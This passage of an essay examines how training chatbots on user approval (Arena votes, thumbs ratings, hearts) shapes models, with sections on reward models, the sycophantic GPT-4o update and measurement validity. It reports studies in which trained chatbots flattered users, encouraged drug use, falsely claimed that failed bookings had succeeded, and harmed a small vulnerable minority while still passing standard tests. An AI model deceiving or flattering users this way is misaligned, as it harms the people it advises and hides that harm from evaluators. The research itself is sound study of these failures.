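Arena votes supply the kind of paired answers that reward models usually train on, and they can also be used to test reward models. Frick and colleagues built a test set from these votes. In introducing it, Arena notes that training a model against a reward model can cost millions of dollars, so developers need to know beforehand whether to trust the reward model.

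A reward model that scores high on that test is good at predicting what Arena's visitors prefer, which isn't always what a developer wants. WildReward, for example, trailed on Arena votes but led when style favoured the incorrect answer. Some of a reward model's errors on the test must be due to the votes themselves, since even two experts don't always agree. A reward model that matched every vote would also have learned the careless ones.

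Arena has begun to use reward models in place of voters. Its *Product Changelog* (2026) announced AutoEvals in July, which rank models using reward models built on millions of visitors' preferences. Arena also has a router, a program that decides which model should answer each request. *Multimodal Max* (2026) describes it as powered by more than five million votes. These products are quicker than waiting for people to vote. However, a reward model learns from votes on past models, so it may misjudge a new model that writes differently. This happened when a model trained on forum votes had to judge text written by AI.

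### Arena as a business in 2026

The votes are now the basis of a large company. Arena (2026) reported more than ten million monthly users and 82 million votes in June. It earns revenue by selling detailed evaluations to AI labs and other companies. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that this revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million eight months after the service began. Customers pay for what they use, however, so the income may not recur. In October, the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

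Arena therefore earns money from companies that it ranks. That doesn't show that it favours them, but it makes outside checks more important. In 2025, Arena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names. In its current rules, it mentions only periodic releases of "portions" of its data, but says that anyone can audit the leaderboard using the public data.

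In response to the complaint that visitors don't check facts, Arena has offered a ranking since July 2026 that combines votes with the accuracy of models' factual claims, with accuracy weighted at 25% by default. To build it, Arena labelled over two million claims from about 170,000 battles. This should stop a model from reaching the top with confident inventions like Dorothy's line. But Arena explains in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) that users have to switch the new ranking on in a menu, so the ranking most people see still relies on voters to check facts.

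For AI agents, Arena has partly moved away from votes. The Agent Arena leaderboard, launched in June 2026, uses users' behaviour, such as downloading a file, expressing disapproval or trying again. Developers take the same kinds of signal from their own logs, and the meaning is just as uncertain in both cases. In September, Arena changed its score for how well a model responds to correction, because the old score gave no credit to a model that got things right the first time.

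After *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed treating usage on OpenRouter as a different kind of public vote. OpenRouter lets developers switch easily between models and publishes how much each one is used. Its customers have real tasks, often run their own tests and pay for the models they use, so they have more reason than Arena's visitors to care whether an answer is correct. But their choices also reflect price, and as Willison points out, one very large customer could change the ranking by switching models.

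## What models learn when users' approval is the target

A company that tests 27 variants on Arena and releases the most popular one has selected for whatever visitors like. Training a model on users' approval selects for this more strongly, because each round of training builds on the replies that got the most approval in the last. Training on the hearts users gave Meta AI's replies produced a chatbot that said goodbye at odd moments. A more serious possibility is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

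### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

Suppose that a user's approval of a reply is the sum of two scores, one for accuracy and one for flattery. Across the replies in a company's existing logs, accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points, flattery has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the two are uncorrelated. Approval then has a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy. Anyone who checked would conclude that approval is an excellent measure of accuracy, which is true for those replies.

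The company now trains the model to raise approval. Raising accuracy by one point takes four units of training effort, because the model has to correct mistakes it used to make. Raising flattery by one point takes one unit, but a model that flatters stops correcting people, so every four-point increase in flattery lowers accuracy by one point. The table shows what eight units of effort can achieve.

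| Where the effort goes | Accuracy | Flattery | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| All into accuracy | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| All into flattery | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Training on approval alone will favour the last row, where approval is up by half and accuracy is down by a fifth. Users' tastes haven't changed. Approval and accuracy were correlated before only because the logs contained few replies that were both very flattering and inaccurate.

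Real training doesn't have a fixed budget of effort, so what makes a behaviour cheap to increase? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, answer this for prompts in which the user holds a false belief. They treat each possible reply as either agreeing with the belief or correcting it. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of training is

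new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is how strongly training favours higher scores. Suppose the starting model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing reply one point above every correction. The share of agreeing replies rises to 40% when β is 1, 65% when β is 2 and 83% when β is 3. If the starting model agreed only 0.1% of the time, the share would still be below 1% when β is 2. Training therefore easily increases a behaviour if the model already shows it fairly often and it scores better than the alternative.

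This also helps explain why a correlation across replies to different questions is a poor guide to training, which compares replies to the same question. If a model's replies to a question all give the same facts and differ only in how warm their tone is, training on the score can select only for tone.

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies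 had scored higher, and less common on the rest.

These were general reward models, not models that predict thumbs or heart ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because someone with a false belief may prefer a reply that agrees with it. If they are right, thumbs ratings are a riskier signal than annotators' judgements, because the users who give them are always judging replies to their own prompts.

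The team also proposes subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of one point would keep agreement at 20%. They prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible. But the developer needs a program that can detect when a user is wrong and when a reply agrees, and a model trained against that program may learn forms of agreement that the program misses.

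### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a sycophantic update is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. This update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, changed how the model used memory of past chats, and brought in fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check,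 and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

Changes to training that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary reward gives a flattering reply one point less than a frank one. One change to training adds 0.6 points to the flattering reply, and a second adds another 0.6. With either change alone, the frank reply still scores 0.4 points higher, but with both, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher and training starts to favor flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal this.

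A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler first explanation, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The later, more tentative account is probably better, but outsiders can't check either. OpenAI didn't publish the weights for its reward signals or measurements of sycophancy before and after. Unlike Meta in its test of hearts, it also didn't report a comparison with a version trained without the added signal.

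The checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and how much people use the product. This was a weak check on a model trained partly on thumbs ratings, because a model that has learned to win approval should do well when approval is measured. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

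By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to

- test for sycophancy before each release
- treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good
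- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let some users try new versions early and comment on them
- revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily

It also planned to let users choose between several default personalities. This would help people who dislike flattery, but would also let those who enjoy it choose more.

### Training on simulated users

Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what training on users' ratings might do in the worst case (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They built four settings in which a harmful reply could earn a better rating than a good one.

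- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool failed. Users could not see this, and they gave low ratings if the chatbot mentioned an error.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they tried it, they enjoyed it and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly.
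- In political conversations, users gave high ratings to agreement with their views.

A language model simulated the users and rated the conversations. In each round, the chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, talked to these simulated users. The team labelled the highest-rated conversations as good and the lowest-rated as bad, then trained the chatbot on them with a method that doesn't require good and bad examples to be paired. The team repeated this cycle until ratings stopped rising.

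The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of the settings. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and violence, agreeing with extreme political views, and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

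Not everyone in therapy would reward bad advice, so the team varied the share of users who did. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to identify them from their descriptions and give them such replies, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even after the team removed hints in the descriptions that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Any recognisable difference between the two groups seems to be enough, because the chatbot gets more reward by treating them differently.

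Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users were vulnerable and a chatbot gave harmful advice to all of them and nobody else, a test on typical users would find harm in only 2% of conversations, and a test that left out the users' descriptions might find none. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The safeguards the team tried had mixed results. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, which made the chatbot look safer than it was. Having a second language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, although the filter caught most of the openly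 harmful conversations, the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead.

One objection is that the users were simulated and the researchers decided what they would reward. Williams and colleagues concede that their ratings do not represent real users in every setting, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. But they argue that a small minority of users who reward harmful replies is enough to produce the result, and that some people do like validation, overlook delayed harm, or fail to notice what a chatbot has done out of sight. They also argue that an experiment on real users would be expensive and possibly unethical. As partial evidence from real people, they cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback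 taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

This answer makes the risk plausible but does not show how likely it is. The simulated users reliably rewarded harm and rated many conversations, while real ratings are noisy and rare. If one message in a thousand gets a rating, as with hearts on Meta AI, and 2% of raters are vulnerable, a million messages will yield 20 ratings from vulnerable people. A billion messages would yield 20,000, which might be enough for a model to learn from. The danger is probably greatest for the largest companies, and for products that attract vulnerable people or ask every user for a rating.

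### How real people rate sycophantic replies

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on whether people reward sycophancy, with a total of 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

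Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher than non-sycophantic ones. In the live conversations, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were also 0.61 points more willing to use it again. Yet they were about one point more convinced that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The differences in ratings are small, but training can amplify them if they are consistent.

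The main weakness of the experiments is that the other chatbot disapproved of what the user had done, so people may simply have disliked being criticised. The researchers tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, and a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. The chatbots were unlabelled and came in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. These participants tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most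 objective advice.

In another of the team's experiments, 391 people rated either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot on several kinds of support. The sycophantic one scored higher for understanding and validation, but the team found no significant difference in practical advice or new perspectives. A thumbs-up would combine all of these into one rating, and a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score validation highly.

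There is weaker evidence that people want more flattery than they already get. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and randomly assigned each participant to one of them. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day week, and in the other, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. The table shows how three of the four versions performed on automated tests.

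| Version | Agreed with users' stated views | Accuracy when users pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Participants found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the version with no special instructions. But they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the version with no special instructions. The finished emails did not differ significantly in quality. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery. Still, the results suggest that people penalise disagreement more reliably than they reward additional praise. Training on such ratings might therefore remove frank replies without making a chatbot more flattering.

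*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared more and less sycophantic chatbots as helpers for novices solving technical problems. Participants felt that they improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot, and found it better at suggesting alternatives. But they rated the two about equally for helpfulness and reliability, and mostly did not notice the sycophancy. When the less sycophantic chatbot disagreed with one participant's mistaken theory about why a model was performing badly, the participant kept believing the theory and marked the chatbot down for reliability. A developer who trained the chatbot on that rating would teach it to confirm the mistake.

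### Ratings of real conversations

All these experiments used chatbots that researchers had instructed to behave in a certain way. Sharma and colleagues instead examined ordinary conversations with Claude, looking for what they call disempowerment potential. They distinguish three kinds:

- The conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory.
- The user hands moral judgements over to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
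- The user hands over personal decisions or actions, such as what to write to a partner.

Claude models classified the conversations, and over 95% of their labels were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, severe cases of each kind were rarer than one in a thousand. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common, at 0.076%. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

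In the team's separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds and across all subjects. The low ratings from users who regretted acting on Claude's advice are therefore an exception, and users seem to reward much of the harm that they don't notice.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment, partly because each rating covers a whole conversation. Potential for harm also does not mean that harm occurred. Someone who asks for a script for a difficult phone call, uses it and is glad they did may have had good reason to give a thumbs-up.

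Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a preference model (a reward model) trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the replies that the preference model scored highest. Selecting more strictly for high scores barely changed how common disempowering replies were. The preference model gave little protection, but it lacked the bias found in users' ratings. This fits OpenAI's belief that its primary reward had restrained sycophancy until other signals weakened its influence. However, the prompts were artificial, and the program that labelled the replies was inconsistent.

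### What developers say about using feedback

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) stated that the company had "changed how we use feedback" after the GPT-4o update and was working on measuring whether ChatGPT is useful over the long term, not only whether users liked an answer at the time. The statement does not specify whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings still serve as a reward in training, or with what weight.

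Among other developers, Nie and colleagues at Meta advise against using such signals as a direct reward, but Cursor does so. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, recommend reward models that explicitly account for users' empowerment, but this is a research proposal, not a company commitment.

OpenAI's emphasis on the long term makes sense for harms that users discover later, such as bad advice they come to regret. Flattery may still raise its measures, though. The company says it cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, but it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy made people more willing to return.

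The preference for sycophancy does not seem to fade quickly either. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. Throughout, users of the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, and they felt increasingly understood. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. The effect is small and the study was short, but a company that measured only satisfaction with the chatbot would have recorded an improvement.

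## What researchers no longer control and how they can regain it

The three-week study could detect a difference in people's social lives because the researchers assigned chatbots at random and asked every group the same questions. Developers who work from logs have usually done neither. Users choose when to respond and what they mean by it, and the product limits what they see and which buttons they can press.

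### What changes when users and platforms make the choices

Researchers who run a study know who took part, but in a log, a change in the results may come from the model or from the people responding. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations Claude users rated, potentially disempowering ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released new models at about that time. But different people may also have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more, and the ratings alone don't show which explanation is right.

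People may also mean different things when they press the same button. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that Twitter users favourite tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with practitioners from seven large platforms. The paper gives the example of someone who likes a photo of a celebrity at the Grammys and may be approving of the awards, the artist or her dress.

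A log also omits whatever the system did not show, which can create false patterns. Suppose that half of all posts are well made, half are engaging, and the two qualities are unrelated. A feed that hides posts with neither quality will show three equal groups: only well made, only engaging, and both. Among the posts shown, half of the well-made ones are engaging, compared with all of the others. Good quality therefore appears to reduce engagement, although it has no effect. A chatbot that writes several replies and shows only the highest-scoring one can produce the same kind of distortion.

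Forum votes influence later votes, and some social media users press buttons only to affect others. Cunningham and colleagues describe users who report or block posts to make them less visible to everyone else. Private chats mostly prevent both problems, but someone who praises a jailbroken reply to encourage more of the same is also giving feedback strategically.

Finally, a product change can alter what a signal means. When Twitter began playing videos automatically, a watched video presumably became weaker evidence that the user wanted to watch it. Defaults can matter even more. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default, so neither figure measures how many people prefer hidden counts.

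Han and colleagues had a related difficulty explaining how training on hearts had changed their chatbot. They wrote that the changes were especially hard to interpret because the reward was "defined by users, not by researchers". Annotation guidelines are a starting point for working out what annotators meant by a good answer, but nobody wrote guidelines for when users should give a heart.

### The case against annotators

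Han and colleagues nevertheless prefer a signal that users define. They argue that annotators' judgements reflect what researchers decided to ask for, when the aim should be to please and help users. InstructGPT's hedging about the cannonball supports their argument. Meta's live test shows that training on hearts earns more hearts, but it doesn't show that hearts are closer than annotators' choices to what users value.

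Annotators may not have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research. In a 1964 study, people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost random answers on several issues. Other people make up their minds on the spot, choosing A over B but then scoring B higher. Annotators can also understand "helpful" differently, with one looking for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. Each may answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding.

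When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets, the majority verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any annotators will reverse some close votes, and consistent annotators can still be wrong, but the results depend heavily on whose answers researchers keep. The team accepts that preferences are probably stable when one response is plainly better. Inconsistency is the biggest problem for questions about values.

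These are good reasons to distrust annotation, but they only weakly support using logs instead, because a user tapping a heart may be just as unsure as an annotator, or have just as personal an idea of what is helpful. Researchers who run a study can discover that their measurement is poor by repeating a question, rewording it or swapping the order of the answers, which they can rarely do with a log.

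### What evidence would settle the question

Whether clicks or annotators are better depends on what a developer wants to measure. The relevant standard is construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. Milli, Belli and Hardt take five kinds of evidence for it from a handbook on educational and psychological testing. The table applies them to one purpose, measuring whether a chatbot gives good advice.

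| Evidence | Question about thumbs-up | Question about annotators' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Can one button express what makes advice good? | Do the guidelines cover what users need? |
| Reasons for responding | Do users press it because of the advice, or to say thank you? | Do annotators weigh the advice, or pick the longer answer? |
| Internal structure | Do users who press it also write approving messages? | Do annotators repeat their verdicts when the wording changes? |
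| Relation to other measures | Does it predict whether users are glad of the advice a month later? | Do the choices predict the same thing? |
| Consequences | Does a model trained on it leave users better off? | Does a model trained on the choices do so? |

The last two rows can be compared directly. A month after users received advice, a company could ask a random sample of them how it had turned out, then check whether their own thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings or annotators' judgements of the same replies had predicted the outcomes better. Neither measure would probably be better for every purpose. Users' ratings may well be more reliable on whether a reply was warm enough, and a doctor's judgement on whether it was safe.

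### Inferring value from behaviour on Twitter

Milli, Belli and Hardt tried to use a log to measure something that researchers had chosen. They studied notifications in which Twitter recommended a tweet, using three days of data from millions of users. The log recorded actions such as opening the notification, replying or watching a video, but not whether people valued the notification. Copied chat replies are ambiguous in the same way.

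The researchers' solution was an anchor, a behaviour whose meaning they were willing to assume. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. Many people who dislike a notification don't press the button either, so the researchers also had to estimate how often such people do press it. To do this, they used notifications that Twitter had sent at random. They assumed that none of these had any value, and that half of those chosen by Twitter's algorithm did.

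As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose users open 4% of the random notifications. If 50,000 of 100,000 ordinary notifications have no value, users should open about 2,000 of those 50,000. If 200 people open a notification and press "See less often", the rate of pressing the button among people who opened a notification they didn't value is 200 / 2,000, or 10%. If 1% of the people who opened a notification and replied press the button, then about 1% / 10%, or one in ten, didn't value the notification. This works only if people who don't value a notification are equally likely to press the button whether or not they reply.

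The table shows some of the actual estimates. The last column comes from a version of the model that left out the link between opening a notification and pressing "See less often".

| Behaviour | Probability that the user valued the notification | Same, ignoring the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked it inside the app | 65% | 32% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 69% | 44% |
| Watched the video | 77% | 25% |
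| Followed a link | 84% | 32% |
| Replied | 93% | 57% |

People often have to open a notification to discover that they don't want it, so they are more likely to press "See less often" after opening it. In a model that omits this link, opening counts as a sign of dislike. The team added the link after seeing that most behaviours appeared to lower the chance of value, which looked wrong. The correction makes sense, but the researchers chose the model partly because its results matched their expectations, so the plausible results are weak evidence that it is right. They tested only the model's internal structure and did not compare its estimates with what users said.

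### Comparing engagement with what users say they want

A later audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 806 Twitter users recruited in February 2023. For each person, the team used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm, which ranks by predicted engagement, would have shown them. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

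Users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and its political choices 0.18 lower. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. For political tweets, then, engagement and stated preferences seem to conflict.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed. But almost all of the drop in partisan content came from removing tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. So giving people what they ask for can have its own drawbacks. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so the result might have been different with more civil tweets available.

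In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared 715 American users' personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values (a correlation of 0.30), but posts the algorithm promoted tended not to (−0.15). Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, while replies hardly did, and for Democrats the correlation for replies was slightly negative.

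This fits poorly with the 93% estimate for replies, although the two studies measured different things and the newer one had labelled engagement data from only 149 people. Still, someone who enjoys arguing with a post they hate has no reason to press "See less often", so the anchor would count that post as valued. Whether that is correct depends on what the researchers mean by value.

### Random exposure, short surveys and later ratings

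Randomly assigning users to versions of a product restores researchers' control over who sees what, but they must still choose what to measure and for how long. Cunningham and colleagues note that tests before a launch typically run for one or two weeks. Facebook once removed several quality filters for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered by three months. If the aim was lasting use, short tests would have favoured the wrong version both times. OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o had a similar weakness.

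A short survey of randomly chosen users lets the company decide whom to ask and what to ask them. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts. Most posts never get a survey response, so platforms train models to predict the answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain around 4% of the variation in the answers.

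Survey wording also affects the answers. People may answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make other people angry. Users rarely choose anything but a four or five on a five-point scale, and YouTube has responded by offering four grades of "good" and only one of "not good". A company can also search for a question that produces the answer it wants. Randomly selecting users to survey doesn't help much if only the keenest reply.

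Surveys taken straight after a chat also miss whatever the user learns later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, using a larger language model to play the customer and judge the service. The larger model judged one version immediately after each conversation, and the other only after learning whether the purchase met the customer's needs. The team then had 200 people shop in a mock store for products that met set requirements, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shoppers rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product was suitable.

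| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on later judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings of the two chatbots barely differ, although one chatbot led far more people into purchases they regretted. This strongly supports waiting until users know the outcome before collecting ratings, but participants learned the outcome within the same session. Real outcomes can take months and depend on many things besides the chatbot, and the company learns of them only if users come back to report them. Many replies, such as a condolence letter, have no outcome that anyone could check.

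Liang and colleagues propose training chatbots on simulated outcomes. They argue that errors in the simulation do less harm than errors in a user's expectations, because the chatbot can't improve a simulated outcome by misleading the user about it. That removes one incentive to deceive, but a simulation that wrongly predicts what happens to people would still reward bad advice.

### Auditing a random sample

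A developer can also keep the proxy signal and measure how wrong it is. Suppose a classifier reads a million chats and reports that 80% of users were satisfied. The company picks 1,000 of these chats at random and has each one judged carefully. In this sample the classifier also reports 80%, but careful judgement gives 65%. The classifier is 15 points too generous, so the corrected estimate for the million chats is

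80% − (80% − 65%) = 65%

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this method for scientific data in general. Here the estimate equals the audit's own result, but the full log helps when the audited sample is slightly unusual. If the classifier had reported 82% for the audited chats, the sample would probably have contained too many satisfied users by chance. The estimate would then be 80% − (82% − 65%), or 63%.

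The standard error of the audit alone is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000) = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 62% to 68%. With the classifier included, the formula becomes

√(variance of the classifier's errors / 1,000 + variance of its labels / 1,000,000)

An error is the classifier's label (1 or 0) minus the label from a careful judgement. At best, the classifier wrongly gives a 1 to 15% of chats and labels the rest correctly. The variance of its errors is then 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275, and the standard error falls to 1.1 points. The million free labels therefore improve the estimate about as much as 780 additional careful judgements would.

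At worst, the classifier's labels are unrelated to satisfaction. It would then wrongly label 28% of chats as satisfactory and 13% as unsatisfactory, and the standard error would rise to 2.0 points, compared with 1.5 if the classifier were ignored. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting the classifier's weight, which can be reduced to zero to bring the standard error back to 1.5 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the classifier is biased.

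The correction applies to the average and does not identify which chats the classifier got wrong, so a model trained on the classifier's labels would still learn those errors. The correction also holds only for the version audited, so each new version needs its own audit. If the company trained its chatbot to score well on the classifier and the reported figure rose to 90%, subtracting the old 15 points would give 75%, but real satisfaction might have fallen. If the company audits 1,000 chats per version and uses only those to estimate satisfaction, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about 2.1 points, so it could easily miss a change of three points.

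Missing answers can matter more than sampling error. Suppose careful judgement requires asking the users, and 100 of the 1,000 don't answer. If 65% of the other 900 were satisfied, the true figure for the sample could be anywhere from 58.5% to 68.5%, depending on how many of the missing 100 were satisfied. Somebody also has to define satisfaction, and although an audit can measure how far a classifier departs from careful judgement, it can't establish whether the reviewers used the right definition.

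### Who can see the logs

Usually only the company that runs a chatbot can draw a random sample of its chats, and privacy limits even its own researchers. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool designed to protect privacy, to analyse Claude conversations, and viewed no user's data without permission. They could study only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether someone regretted Claude's advice weeks later unless the person mentioned it in the same chat.

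Outsiders have much less information. Han and colleagues published the 0.95 correlation between their heart model's scores and real changes in hearts, but removed the numbers from the graph, so nobody else can recalculate the correlation. Lambert and colleagues observed in 2023 that finished language models were heavily scrutinized, but that developers had seldom released the reward models behind them. Some developers have released reward models since, but an outsider who notices that a chatbot says goodbye too often still usually can't tell which reward caused it.

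Researchers can regain some control by recruiting users directly. Both audits of Twitter's feed used browser extensions that participants agreed to install, and developers agreed to share the coding sessions in SWE-chat. This approach lets outside researchers study their own questions, but only with people willing to take part. In the 2023 audit, 53% of participants were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey.

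Consent affects companies' own data in the same way. Rules on training with users' chats vary between companies, products and countries, and one important difference is whether they include people who never change the setting. Including them covers more people, many of whom never made a deliberate choice, but without them the training data may come from a small and unusual group. Meta's figures for hidden like counts suggest how large the difference could be. Changing the default could therefore change a company's average ratings even if no user had changed their mind about the chatbot.
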